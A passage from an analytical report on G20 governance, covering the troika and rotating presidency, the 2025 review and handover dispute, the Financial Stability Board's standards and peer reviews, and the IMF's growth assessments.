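| 2024 | India | Brazil | South Africa |
| 2025 | Brazil | South Africa | United States |
| 2026 | South Africa | United States | United Kingdom |
| 2027 | United States | United Kingdom | The 2028 host |

South Africa's term therefore ran from 2024 to 2026, and the American term runs from 2025 to 2027. Only one of the three members changes each year, so in principle two of them always took part in the previous year's discussions.

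The outgoing host passes on records and advice, as Australia did for Turkey. The current host decides how to use them and can ignore them entirely, because the troika gives the previous host a right to advise but no veto.

At Cannes, the leaders also agreed on how to choose the hosts. They named Mexico, Russia, Australia and Turkey for the years through 2015. After that, the presidency would rotate among regional groups, beginning with an Asian group of China, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. This regional principle appears in the Cannes declaration of 2011, although Hagebölling dates it to 2012. There are five groups, according to the *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) from South Africa's G20 presidency, and China became the first host under the new system in 2016.

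The Asian group hosted every three years, with China in 2016, Japan in 2019 and Indonesia in 2022, whereas a strict rotation among five groups would give each a turn every five years. The rotation also doesn't ensure a balance between richer and poorer members. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa hosted in succession, so the 2024 troika contained no advanced economy. The two presidencies after South Africa's went to the United States and the United Kingdom. Many members would now like advanced and emerging economies to alternate as far as possible, though a few object to any formal distinction between members based on income.

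Members also want to know the order of hosts earlier, as G7 members already do, so that they can budget and plan. At present, a regional group first has to choose which of its countries will host.

### Co-chairs and borrowed memory

The G20 works in two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run the finance track, which dates from 1999, and their deputies do much of what sherpas do elsewhere. Sherpas oversee the sherpa track, which covers everything else, including employment, health, energy and anti-corruption.

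In the sherpa track, the presidency usually chairs the working groups alone, so the chair of nearly every group changes on the same day. The finance track reduces this disruption by using co-chairs. A co-chair from another country can stay when the presidency moves on and explain the group's plans to the new host. Hagebölling found that governments sometimes copy the troika inside a working group and sometimes pick co-chairs for their knowledge of the subject.

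One group in the sherpa track, the Anti-Corruption Working Group, also has co-chairs. The leaders set it up in 2010, and the presidency chairs it with one other member. It follows two-year action plans, so an incoming host may find that the group has already agreed its work for the coming year. The host can still add a favourite subject, but to start afresh it would have to persuade the other members to abandon the existing plan. Nearly 60 percent of members count these plans among the G20's most effective anti-corruption tools, according to South Africa's G20 Presidency, and several think other groups should copy the arrangement.

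International organizations also help the G20 keep track of past work. The OECD and the United Nations Development Programme have jointly organized workshops for the Development Working Group at the start of each presidency, so that officials can pick up the previous year's work. The two organizations also prepared the group's detailed reviews of its commitments in 2019 and 2023. Their staff stay in post when the presidency changes, which gives the G20 some of the continuity of a secretariat, at least in this group.

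But the organizations cannot enforce the G20's procedural agreements. At Seoul in 2010, members agreed to invite no more than five guest countries to a summit. South Africa had nine in 2025. A secretariat could have reminded the host of the limit, but so could any other member. The members had no way to make the limit binding, and probably did not want to offend an invited country.

### Inside the German presidency of 2017

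Hagebölling gives the most detailed account of how this works in a single year. He spent several months with a unit of the German economics ministry in summer 2017, when Germany held the presidency. He then used the presidency's website to build a dataset of its 114 face-to-face meetings, recording the date, level and track of each.

Government experts dealt with technical questions in 18 working groups and task forces, which formed the lowest level of the structure. Above them, ministers met on subjects such as foreign affairs, trade and digital policy. The sherpas connected the experts, the ministers and the presidency, except in the finance track, where the finance deputies did this. The sherpas and the finance deputies each met five times, about every two months. The leaders' summit in Hamburg was the highest level.

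The German calendar had about ten meetings a month, each with a few dozen to several hundred participants. Activity dropped for a month after the summit in July and then returned to its usual level. Hagebölling concludes that the coming change of presidency did not interrupt the work. If the forum only prepared for summits, it would have held few meetings until the following spring.

The Hamburg declaration also reflects how much of the work happened outside the summit, as it refers 37 times to the G20's own ministerial meetings, dialogues and working groups. At the summit, the leaders settled the last disputes over the text and could also bargain across subjects. For instance, a government might accept a sentence on trade in exchange for one on climate, which two separate groups of experts could not easily arrange.

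A later article, *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Hagebölling, 2024), argues that the G20 replaced a formal central office with the troika, the sherpas and information technology. The troika connects one year with the next, the sherpas coordinate the work within a year, and a shared online platform lets officials exchange documents without a headquarters. When the pandemic prevented travel in 2020, the leaders met by video. But the G20 holds many meetings in person, which suggests that technology mostly helps officials prepare for them.

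His evidence for the sherpas and the technology is strong. His evidence for the troika is weaker, because data from one presidency can show that meetings continued until the handover but not whether the next host kept the commitments. Hagebölling's count of subjects in summit declarations from 2008 to 2017 strengthens the case for the troika slightly. A subject stayed on the agenda for seven summits on average, so hosts did not routinely discard what they inherited. But a subject can stay on the agenda for years while each host launches a new initiative on it and lets the previous host's lapse.

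Germany was also an unusually well-equipped host, with a large civil service and the money to enlarge its sherpa's team for the year. Its 2017 presidency shows what the troika can do when a capable government invests in it, but a poorer or less willing host might get much less out of it.

### The members' own verdict

In 2024 the leaders asked their sherpas to evaluate the G20's first full cycle of presidencies since 2008. South Africa ran the review in 2025, with the OECD, the South African Institute of International Affairs and the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group as "knowledge partners". Twenty of the 21 members and seven of the nine guest countries replied to a survey in May and June. The sherpas discussed the same questions at Sun City in late June, and a panel of experts, including former sherpas and finance deputies, gave its own advice. The final report came out on 14 November.

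Because the G20 has no permanent staff, it borrowed researchers from an international organization and two academic centres to assess its record. Two of these partners had some stake in the answers. The survey asked how useful international organizations were, and the OECD is one. It also asked about access to old G20 documents, which many governments look up in the University of Toronto's collection. However, the report's findings are based on members' answers, and its recommendations are based on points where those answers broadly agreed.

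Fifteen of the 20 members said the G20's effectiveness had declined over time, three thought it had improved, and two saw no change. Members blamed geopolitical tension, an agenda that had become too broad, and weak continuity from year to year. They also rated the G20's response to the COVID-19 pandemic lower than its response to the financial crisis in almost every category.

A secretariat could have helped with continuity but done little about the other two causes. Some members said that governments had less reason to coordinate their economic policies once the crisis had passed, and that several had turned to unilateral measures. The survey records officials' opinions of a process they take part in, so it is a better measure of their frustration than of the results.

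Members' views on informality have hardly changed since Cannes. Sixteen of 20 consider the present level appropriate, and members broadly agree that the G20 should not become more formal. Yet only one in five rates it effective at implementing and monitoring its commitments. Some members see no contradiction, arguing that governments agree to so much in the G20 because the promises do not bind them, and that stricter monitoring would lead to fewer or weaker promises.

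Members rate monitoring by international organizations much higher than the G20's own. Three quarters agreed that these organizations had been effective at checking commitments when the G20 asked them to. The organizations have data and permanent staff, and they usually report on a specific set of promises. The comparison somewhat favors them, because the G20 tends to give them the commitments that are easiest to measure. But their higher rating helps explain why members want more stocktaking with outside help yet still do not want an office of their own.

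G20 members gave the troika a lukewarm rating. Nine of the 20 members agreed that the rotating presidency and troika had followed up effectively on past commitments, three disagreed and eight were neutral. They split the same way on the question about handover conventions. According to South Africa's G20 Presidency, several members said the troika helped pass on knowledge, while some thought the G20 underused it.

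Some of them proposed that the three hosts agree on high-level objectives for their whole period of cooperation. A working group could then plan for three years, and each host would have less room to start afresh. Many others, along with the expert panel, warned that this could conflict with every presidency's right to set its own agenda. A host puts a great deal of money and political effort into its year, and some would be less willing to volunteer if they had to carry out a programme that two other governments had helped to write.

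The final recommendation was to keep the troika and strengthen its role in coordinating longer-term priorities, but this did not settle the disagreement. If the current host may reject a joint objective, the objective adds little to the advice hosts already receive. If the host may not, the troika gains a power over the presidency that the leaders did not clearly give it at Cannes.

The same right to set the agenda contributes to the overload that members complain about. By 2025 the G20 had 21 working groups, 15 of them in the sherpa track, and South Africa also ran three task forces. One member spoke of "inflationary inertia". Four fifths of members were unhappy with the number of sherpa-track groups, but only 15 percent raised similar concerns about the finance track. The expert panel discussed a list of possible groups from which each presidency would activate a few. Cameron had recommended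 automatic expiry dates for much the same purpose 14 years earlier.

Members agreed more about the archive. About 70 percent said they could not easily access the documents of past presidencies, and many relied on Toronto's collection or on whatever international organizations had kept. Members therefore proposed a central online repository, with a public section for final documents and a secure one for drafts. Many suggested hosting it on the current presidency's website. That would be cheap and informal, but the whole collection would have to move every December, and the archive would depend on the goodwill of each new host.

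### The handover of 2025

Eight days after the review came out, the G20 leaders met in Johannesburg without the United States, which was due to take the next presidency. President Donald Trump justified the boycott by claiming that South Africa persecuted its white Afrikaner minority, which the South African government denied. His administration had also objected to South Africa's themes of solidarity, equality and sustainability since the start of the year. The United States was a member of the troika throughout this period.

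The two governments disagree about the handover. The United States wanted the acting head of its embassy to receive the presidency at the close of the summit. President Cyril Ramaphosa's office refused because it considered it improper for a head of state to hand over to an embassy official of that rank. South Africa says it then passed the presidency to an American embassy official at its foreign ministry. Trump says South Africa refused to hand over to a senior American representative who attended the closing ceremony. On 26 November he announced that South Africa would therefore receive no invitation to the 2026 summit in Miami.

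Despite the dispute over the ceremony, the United States took over the presidency on 1 December, as planned. South Africa should have been in the troika for 2026 as the previous host, but it was absent when the United States convened the sherpas in Washington later that month. The troika had in practice shrunk to the United States and the United Kingdom, without the member that had the most recent experience of running the G20.

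The new presidency promised a slimmer G20 and chose three themes: less regulation, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. Most members had also wanted fewer groups and priorities, so they had some reason to welcome a shorter agenda. But the review recommended that the sherpas hold a discussion before groups were paused or restructured, and most members had asked for better follow-through on multi-year work. South Africa's task forces on food security and on inequality had no obvious successor among the American themes, though its third, on artificial intelligence and data, overlapped with new technologies.

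Projects housed in other organizations are better protected against this kind of change. For example, the Food and Agriculture Organization hosts the G20's information system on agricultural markets, and the World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which pays for poorer countries to prepare for disease outbreaks. Both projects have their own staff and keep operating even if a new G20 presidency takes no interest in them. A task force that exists only inside the G20 has nobody to continue its work after the presidency that created it ends.

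The troika had survived a serious political conflict before. In 2014 it consisted of Russia, Australia and Turkey. That July, a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, and there was talk of excluding Russia from Australia's upcoming summit in Brisbane. Russia's sherpa later recalled that the sherpas, especially those from the troika countries, kept working together with little interruption, and Hagebölling reports that Australian and Turkish officials confirmed this. Russia attended the summit. The sherpas could stay in contact because all three governments allowed it, whereas in 2025 the incoming host did not want its predecessor to take part at all.

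A secretariat probably would not have prevented this. A permanent office could have kept the files, sent every member the same papers and briefed the new American team on unfinished work. But it could not have secured South Africa a seat in Miami, because no treaty gives G20 members a right to attend, and the host sends the invitations. The small office that Cameron proposed would have helped even less, because it would have moved to Washington in December 2025 and worked under the government that had excluded South Africa, which held the chair.

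The G20 would need a rule about who decides on participation, and a host that followed it, to protect a member from exclusion. The leaders did not write such a rule at Cannes, and the review concentrated on guests, future members and the order of presidencies. The other G7 members acted together when they excluded Russia in 2014, whereas the country chairing the G20 made its announcement alone.

The Miami summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026. The United Kingdom then holds the 2027 presidency, with the United States in its troika as the previous host. South Africa will have left the troika by then, so British officials who want to know what happened to South Africa's unfinished projects will have to ask its government directly.

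## The Financial Stability Board: a standing body rebuilt for the G20

One of South Africa's G20 projects outlasted its presidency without help from the troika. In 2025 South Africa asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to review how it checks whether governments carry out the reforms they agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. The FSB published an interim report that October and a second in October 2026, late in the American presidency. The review did not need an American official to take it over, because the FSB has its own staff, chair and committees, whose terms don't follow the G20's calendar.

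### From the Forum to the Board

The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up in February 1999, after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. The Forum was meant to bring regulators, finance ministries and central banks together regularly. About a dozen countries took part, most of them industrialized, according to doc.surf's *Financial Stability Board*, and China, India and Brazil had no seats. A small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) managed the Forum.

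At their first summit, on 15 November 2008, the G20 leaders agreed to bring emerging economies into the Financial Stability Forum. In London the following April they re-established it as the Financial Stability Board, with a broader mandate. Every G20 country became a member, along with Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. Mario Draghi, governor of the Bank of Italy, had chaired the Forum since 2006 and chaired the Board until 2011, according to FSB (2018). The Board kept the Forum's secretariat in Basel, so the G20 had a working office from the start.

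The leaders endorsed the Board's charter that September. The Global Treasurer's *G20 Endorses FSB's Charter to Promote Financial Stability* (2009) summarized the Board's objective as coordinating national authorities and international standard-setting bodies, developing financial policies and promoting their implementation. The Forum had mainly been a place for discussion and cooperation, but the Board also had to follow up on what its members agreed. It reports regularly to the G20's ministers and leaders under the accountability article of the FSB's *Financial Stability Board Charter*. The original 2009 charter required at least two plenary meetings a year and gave more seats to members with larger economies and financial markets. FSB rules required a delegation with more than one seat to put one of its people in the back row.

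The Board has never had a treaty. It is now a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, which makes it the legal entity Cameron wanted in 2011, but its members have no legal duty to do what it recommends. A notice at the front of the FSB's interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), states that the Board's decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations".

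Theories of institutional design have some trouble explaining why the Board was created without a treaty. On the usual account, as Roger summarizes it, governments prefer a formal organization when members have much to gain from cheating, because an autonomous body can report credibly on who broke the rules. Banking fits this account, since a country can attract business by regulating loosely. Roger argues instead that independent officials in powerful states favor informal bodies because these leave them more freedom to work internationally. Central bankers are an obvious example, and a treaty would have given legislatures a say in what they agreed in Basel. His statistics cover organizations created between 1950 and 2005, so they do not test the argument on the Board. Haste in early 2009 might explain the lack of a treaty just as well, because ratification in some twenty countries would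 have taken years.

### Seats, staff and money

The Plenary is the FSB's only decision-making body, and it decides by consensus. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* lists 59 current Plenary representatives from the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of 25 jurisdictions, counting the European Union. Another six come from four international financial institutions, and eight come from six bodies such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for banks.

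The Plenary appoints a chair for three years, renewable once, who may keep a national job while serving. Andrew Bailey, the current chair, is also governor of the Bank of England. Four standing committees, each chaired by a central banker, do much of the preparation. One looks for weaknesses in the financial system (chaired from Canada), one coordinates regulatory policy (the United States), one checks implementation (Japan), and one handles the budget (Switzerland).

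The secretariat has 40 people, far fewer than the Plenary has seats, and most are on loan from member authorities. They support the committees, keep the records and run the website under Secretary General John Schindler. A seconded supervisor knows how the rules work in practice and takes that experience home, but also returns to an employer with an interest in the results.

The BIS hosts the secretariat under a five-year renewable agreement. The budget committee is responsible for finding income beyond what the BIS pays, which would make the FSB less dependent on a single sponsor. None of the funding comes from a G20 presidency's annual budget.

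### The rules for the largest banks

During the crisis, governments spent large sums rescuing banks whose collapse could have brought down others. A bank that expects such a rescue has less reason to avoid risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, the G20 leaders asked the FSB to develop ways of dealing with failing financial groups, to reduce disruption and moral hazard.

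At the Cannes summit in November 2011, the leaders endorsed a set of measures that the FSB had prepared. These included a standard for "resolution", the orderly winding-up or restructuring of a failing bank. The standard described the powers that national authorities needed, such as "bail-in", which turns the bank's debt into shares so that its creditors cover the losses before taxpayers do. The measures also required closer supervision of the largest banks, plans for their recovery or failure, and agreements among the countries where they operate.

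The Basel Committee then devised a method for deciding which banks the strictest rules would cover. It scores each bank on its size, its links to other institutions, its complexity, its cross-border activity and how hard it would be to replace. Since 2011 the FSB and the Basel Committee have used the scores to list 29 or 30 "global systemically important banks" each year. A listed bank must hold additional capital equal to 1 to 3.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, depending on its score. In 2015 the FSB also set a minimum total of shares and long-term debt that these banks must have available to absorb losses.

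The FSB could not impose any of this on a bank. Legislatures had to give their authorities the new powers, and national regulators had to write the rules. By the end of 2025 most jurisdictions had aligned their resolution regimes with the FSB's standard, according to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*. The October 2025 interim report lists what some jurisdictions still lacked, including arrangements to fund a resolution, sufficient legal powers and procedures to carry out a bail-in.

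The FSB checks for such gaps through peer review, in which officials from some member authorities examine the rules and practices of others. A country review looks at one member, and a thematic review compares many members on one subject. The reviewers usually send a questionnaire and draft a report with help from the secretariat. The implementation committee discusses the draft before publication. FSB membership obliges members to take part in peer reviews, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*.

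A 2026 thematic review covered public funding for banks in resolution, which may need cash within hours even after their creditors have absorbed the losses. Fewer than half of the jurisdictions had funding arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to deploy, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. The reviewers, led by Soledad Núñez of the Bank of Spain, recommended that governments decide in advance what money they could provide, give it a clear legal basis and make sure they could recover any losses.

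As the last step, the FSB publishes a progress report on resolution each year. In the 2025 edition, it called progress "evident but uneven" and announced the review of public funding for the following year. A&O Shearman's *FSB 2025 resolution report* notes that the FSB also summarized how ready the largest banks were for resolution. Publication lets the public and governments outside the review team see which parts of the 2011 standard remain unfinished.

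The failure of Credit Suisse in March 2023 was a hard test of the rules. The bank was on the list and had been through years of resolution planning. When its customers withdrew their money, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with emergency loans and a public guarantee, instead of putting it into resolution. Some bondholders took losses, and the failure did not bring down other banks. But the government chose a merger even though it had a resolution plan available, which suggests that such plans look riskier to use during a crisis than when they are drawn up.

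An FSB evaluation in 2021 concluded that the reforms made large banks more resilient and brought net benefits to society, though gaps remained. The Basel Committee is still adjusting the system, and in March 2026 its oversight body endorsed a review of the governance and transparency of the method behind the bank list, according to the committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). The FSB first published a similar list for insurers in 2013, suspended it from 2020 and abandoned it in 2022, after insurance supervisors had developed a broader way to assess risk across their sector.

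### What members finished and what they left undone

The review that South Africa requested covered about 15 years of reforms, far more than the rules for the largest banks. The FSB appointed Randal Quarles as its outside chair. His interim report was based on published implementation reports, with no new checks. He found that members had generally done best on the recommendations agreed soon after the crisis and were slower or less consistent with later ones. The memory of the crisis may have helped at first, and the pandemic later diverted regulators' attention.

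The reform of derivatives traded outside exchanges is largely complete. Regulators wanted standards on pay because bonuses had encouraged excessive risk-taking, and banks have done more to follow them than insurers and asset managers have. Progress on investment funds is weaker, because several jurisdictions have not fully dealt with the risk that investors will withdraw money faster than a fund can sell its assets.

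Quarles gave most attention to Basel III, the main set of international standards for bank capital and liquidity. The Basel Committee published its first parts in 2010 and the last in 2017, with a deadline of January 2023 for the final part. G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, often to urge full and timely implementation. On current projections, nearly twenty years will have passed between the start of the project and its completion. The table gives the position in some of the larger economies when the FSB published its interim report:

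| Jurisdiction | The final Basel III standards in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2023 proposal had failed to win public acceptance, and regulators had announced no new timetable |
| United Kingdom | Due to apply from the start of 2027 |
| European Union | Rules on banks' trading risks finished but postponed |
| India | Rules on trading risks still in draft, and no start date published for those on operational risks |

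Counting countries understates these gaps, because the United States and the United Kingdom are home to some of the world's largest banks. In March 2026 the Basel Committee's oversight body reported that about 75 percent of member jurisdictions had implemented the standards or would do so shortly, and that the others had communicated their plans. The figure includes rules not yet in force, so it probably overstates progress.

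A country can also adopt a standard on time but weaken it through exemptions, which is harder to measure than delay. The Basel Committee therefore compares national rules with its own text and assesses how much any differences matter. Its published summaries find strong compliance overall, but its 2014 assessment rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant". Some variation is intentional, because the FSB usually writes its recommendations in general terms so that countries can adapt them.

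In the foreword to its 2025 annual report, the FSB's leadership acknowledged a slowdown and promised to look for its root causes (FSB, 2026). In the second Quarles report, published on 14 October 2026, the reviewers blamed mainly national factors, including differences in law, market structure and political capacity, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026). But they found that the FSB had not always allowed for these differences, which made some recommendations needlessly difficult or controversial to apply. They advised the FSB to start with high-level principles when a risk is new and add detailed requirements as it learns more.

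When the FSB appointed Quarles in 2025, it expected the final report to assess its monitoring tools (FSB 2025). The FSB's *Reports to the G20* shows a change of emphasis, describing the 2026 report as a study of how the policymaking process could improve implementation. General principles may well get more countries to act, but countries can also more easily claim to have met them. If the FSB relies on such principles more, it will find it harder to show that a member has fallen short.

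### Regulators reviewing regulators

Peer review is open to criticism because the reviewers come from the same small group of agencies that they review. An official who writes a harsh report on a foreign regulator may have to answer that regulator's questions the next year. The Plenary adopts reports by consensus, so a member can also press for softer language about itself.

The Quarles review was open to the same objection. Its chair was external only in that he no longer held a public post. He had previously chaired the FSB and overseen bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve, so part of the record under review was his own. Four Plenary members assisted him, including Ryozo Himino of the Bank of Japan, who chairs the committee that monitors implementation, and the head of Germany's financial regulator.

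Defenders of the arrangement can reply that few outsiders understand bank resolution well enough to judge it, and that supervisors are more likely to share sensitive information with other supervisors than with outsiders. Members also have a reason to be strict with one another, because a country that has imposed higher costs on its own banks wants its competitors to do the same. The FSB also relies on assessments by the IMF and the World Bank, whose staff do not work for the regulators they examine.

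The published findings support much of this reply. The FSB reported that fewer than half of its members had adequate funding arrangements, and it named the United States and the United Kingdom as late with Basel III while the governor of the Bank of England was its chair. A group determined to protect its members would be unlikely to publish such findings. The criticism is stronger on explanations and consequences. The interim report deliberately left out the reasons for non-implementation, although Plenary members knew them better than anyone. A late member also faces nothing comparable to the FATF's grey list, and its own banks may even benefit from the delay.

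### How the work survives a change of presidency

The FSB gives the G20 continuity partly because the institutions that make requests also help answer them. Finance ministers and central bank governors make requests in the G20's finance track. Their ministries and central banks sit in the FSB's Plenary, help write the response and then carry it out at home. Bailey, for example, writes to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the FSB and receives the same letters as one of those governors.

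A new presidency therefore inherits projects that its own officials have already worked on. Before Britain's 2027 presidency, the FSB announced priorities for that year that included AI, non-bank finance, cross-border payments and the digital currencies known as stablecoins, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). Britain could add its own requests but did not need to create a programme. This continuity is one reason some writers have proposed a similar board for AI.

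The FSB also keeps a record of earlier requests. In 2019 the Japanese presidency asked it to study how differences in national rules were dividing financial markets, and six years later Quarles used that report to explain why delays mattered. The report is publicly available on the FSB's website, which lists 269 reports to the G20, while the G20 itself has no such archive.

The FSB's Plenary decides on membership by consensus, so no single country could exclude another the way the United States excluded South Africa from the Miami summit.

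This continuity among officials has limits. A finance ministry can promise a reform in Basel and fail to get it through its legislature, and a new government can change its regulators' instructions, as the American delays over Basel III show. The FSB also revises its plans each year to take account of the incoming presidency's requests. Its interim report describes the climate roadmap that the G20 welcomed in 2021 as a response to what members wanted "at that time", which suggests that demand had since weakened.

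### The Board on the six functions

| Function | Score | How the FSB does it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Strong | A permanent secretariat keeps the records, and the reports are public |
| Drafting | Strong | Staff and committees prepare texts, and the Plenary adopts them |
| Logistics | Strong | The BIS provides the offices and most of the money |
| Analysis | Strong | Central banks and regulators pool their expertise, and the IMF contributes |
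| Monitoring | Mixed | Checks are regular, detailed and public, but members review one another and late ones face no penalty |
| Contact with outsiders | Mixed | Regional groups reach other governments, and the public can comment on drafts |

Countries outside the FSB can join its regional consultative groups, where members explain their plans and encourage neighbors to adopt the same standards. Neither these countries nor private companies have a seat in the Plenary, though the chair can invite company representatives to particular sessions. The FSB publishes many of its proposals for comment and sometimes changes them. In October 2026 it issued 12 sound practices for the use of AI by financial institutions. According to Portfolio, the final text dropped advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that AI agents do not think like people. Banks can afford specialists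 to respond to such consultations. Depositors and taxpayers also bear the cost when a bank fails, but they have few people to respond for them.

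## The IMF and the G20's growth targets

The G20 rebuilt the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation, but it created no equivalent for economic policy as a whole. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, the leaders launched a "Framework for Strong, Sustainable, and Balanced Growth" (G20, 2009), under which members would set common objectives, put forward policies to reach them and assess their progress together. They asked the IMF, whose economists already followed every member country, to analyse how their policies fitted together, and the World Bank to advise on development and poverty.

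The exercise became known as the Mutual Assessment Process. The IMF already reviews its members' economies as part of its treaty duty to oversee the international monetary system. In the new process, governments would assess one another, and the IMF's staff would only supply the analysis.

### Adding up the members' plans

Governments make their economic plans separately, and the forecasts behind those plans can contradict one another. If every country expects its trade surplus to grow, some must be wrong, because one country's surplus is another's deficit. Finance ministries may also assume different oil prices or interest rates.

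In *The G-20 Mutual Assessment Process and the Role of the Fund* (2009), the IMF explained how its staff would find such conflicts. By the end of January 2010, each member would fill in a common template with its policy plans and projections for the next three to five years. The IMF economists responsible for each country would check its figures for internal consistency and take two weeks in February to clear up questions with the country's officials.

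The staff would then build two scenarios for the world economy. The "raw" scenario added up the members' own projections, contradictions included. For the "base case", the staff kept each government's policies as submitted but recalculated the projections using the same oil prices, interest rates and foreign demand for everyone. They also made the current accounts, which record each country's trade and income flows with the rest of the world, add up across countries. The base case showed what would happen if every member carried out its policies, and the staff could compare that result with the growth the leaders wanted.

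The finance deputies and ministers would discuss the first report in April. The staff would then test other combinations of policies, and the deputies would use the results to prepare options for the leaders' summit in June. After another round of analysis, the leaders would consider final recommendations in November. The IMF would also ask other organizations for help in their fields, such as the International Labour Organization on jobs and the World Trade Organization on trade, but the G20 members would draw the conclusions.

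The IMF's lawyers classed this work as technical advice, which the IMF may give "upon request" and either side may decline. Because the ministers kept the right to judge, the process remained voluntary. If the IMF had treated the work as surveillance, it would have had to design and control the process, but it could also have required governments to take part and hand over information.

The arrangement also affected the IMF's other members, most of which are outside the G20. Staff would send each assessment to the G20 and the IMF's Executive Board at the same time, and brief the Board informally before the ministers met. They argued that an earlier Board discussion could weaken the G20's ownership of the process. When the Board reviewed the arrangement in June 2011, most directors wanted to keep it, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 11/72* (2011). Some asked for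 earlier or more formal discussions, and some questioned whether the work was really surveillance.

The leaders received the first results at Toronto in June 2010. In *The G-20 Toronto Summit Declaration*, they concluded that "we can do much better" and cited an estimate by the IMF and the World Bank that more ambitious reforms would raise world output by almost $4 trillion over the medium term. The gain was joint, and the estimate did not settle which governments would have to make the unpopular changes.

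### Choosing countries for closer study

In 2011 the finance ministers agreed on "indicative guidelines" for deciding which members needed closer study. These were reference values for spotting large imbalances, and they did not commit any country to a target. They covered public finances, private saving and debt, and trade and payments with other countries.

According to IMF slides on the guidelines, the rule selected any member with large imbalances in at least two sectors for closer study. Two worrying indicators in the same sector counted only once. For members that produced more than 5 percent of the G20's output, moderate imbalances in two sectors were enough. For example, a country with moderately high public debt and a moderate external deficit would be selected if it produced 8 percent of G20 output, but not if it produced 3 percent. The stricter test for large economies is reasonable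 because their problems do more damage abroad.

IMF staff tried several ways of deciding what counted as "large", including comparisons with other countries and with "structural norms", the values that economic models would predict for a country in its circumstances. The slides show which countries each approach would select. Using a formula made it harder for a presidency to single out a rival or spare a friend, though the members had all agreed to the formula first.

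The guidelines were better at finding imbalances than at reducing them. The IMF's *G-20 Report on Strong, Sustainable, Balanced, and Inclusive Growth* (2018) used them to identify the same nine countries as the year before. IMF staff separately estimated how far each country's current account was from the level its circumstances justified, and found that the total excess had barely changed. China, Germany and South Korea had excessive surpluses, and the United States and the United Kingdom had excessive deficits. The staff recommended that the United States reduce its budget deficit while its government was increasing it. The IMF still included the guidelines in its 2019 report.

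In *Policy Actions Can Reinforce Growth Progress in Many G20 Economies*, IMF economists Fernandez-Arias and Hakobyan (2025) called progress since Pittsburgh "modest". They put the G20's medium-term growth prospects at 2.9 percent, the weakest since the financial crisis, and public debt at a record 102 percent of GDP. Ageing populations and the pandemic account for some of this, so the figures do not measure the effect of the Mutual Assessment Process alone.

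### The Brisbane goal

In February 2014, under Australia's presidency, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors set a growth target specific enough that a miss would be clear. As Callaghan (2014) explained in *The G20's growth agenda*, they committed to raise the G20's combined GDP over five years to 2 percent above the level the IMF had forecast for 2018 in October 2013. That meant roughly 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year.

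Each member wrote a growth strategy for the Brisbane summit that November, and together the strategies contained more than 1,000 commitments. The IMF and the OECD then had to combine commitments as different as a new railway and a change in labour law into a single growth figure.

They first excluded old promises. They counted a commitment only if the member had not made it at the previous year's summit in St Petersburg, the IMF's October 2013 forecast did not include it, and it was not well advanced by September 2013. Otherwise, a government could have claimed credit for reforms already under way.

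OECD economists estimated how the remaining reforms would affect productivity and the supply of labour. If a government promised to open an industry to competition, for instance, they worked out how far the reform would move the country's score on an indicator of how strictly it regulated its markets. They then used past research on how much changes of that size had typically affected output. They treated labour market reforms, taxes and research spending in a similar way.

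The IMF put these results into its model of the G20 economies, along with planned spending on public infrastructure. In the model, better infrastructure makes private investment more productive, so companies invest more. As incomes rise, people buy more imports, and other countries' exporters benefit. The final estimate therefore included gains that each member's reforms brought to the others.

The estimate was 2.1 percent, slightly above the goal. The World Economic Forum's *4 strategies for achieving the G20's growth aims* (2014) took this to mean that the G20 "was able to deliver on its goal". But the members had so far only made promises, and the estimate assumed that they would keep all of them. The public also could not find out how much each country was expected to contribute. In a written answer published by the Parliament of Australia, officials confirmed that the analysis of individual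 countries had not been released.

### How far the members fell short

The IMF, the OECD and the World Bank checked the results each year. They concentrated on about 350 "key commitments" among the original promises and sorted them by whether the member had finished, was still working on them or had made little progress. A commitment counted as finished once the government had taken the necessary legal or administrative steps, even if the economy had not yet responded. Members could comment on the assessment.

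The table combines figures from three notes by the IMF and OECD: *Quantifying the Implementation of G-20 Members’ Growth Strategies* (2015), a draft of *Quantifying the Implementation and Impact of G-20 Members’ Growth Strategies* (2016), and *Quantifying the Implementation and Impact of G-20 Members’ Growth Strategies* (2017). The last column is the estimated effect divided by the 2.1 percent that members promised at Brisbane.

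| Date of check | Brisbane key commitments finished | Estimated effect of all finished measures on G20 GDP by 2018 | Share of the 2.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 49 percent | 0.8 percent | 38 percent |
| August 2016 | 55 percent | 1.0 percent | 48 percent |
| Spring 2017 | 61 percent | 1.2 percent | 57 percent |

By spring 2017, the members had done enough to reach 1.2 percent, or 60 percent of the 2 percent goal. If they had finished everything else in 2018, which the IMF and the OECD considered highly unlikely, they would have reached about 1.4 percent, or 70 percent of the goal. Ministers had valued the full 2 percent at more than $2 trillion, so the 40 percent still missing in 2017 was worth more than $800 billion.

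The 2015 figures also show why counting promises can be misleading. If the 49 percent of promises that were finished had been typical of the whole, they would have been worth about 1.0 percent of GDP (0.49 times 2.1), but they were worth only 0.8 percent. The IMF and the OECD said this was because several large countries were behind the average and many of the finished measures had little effect on GDP.

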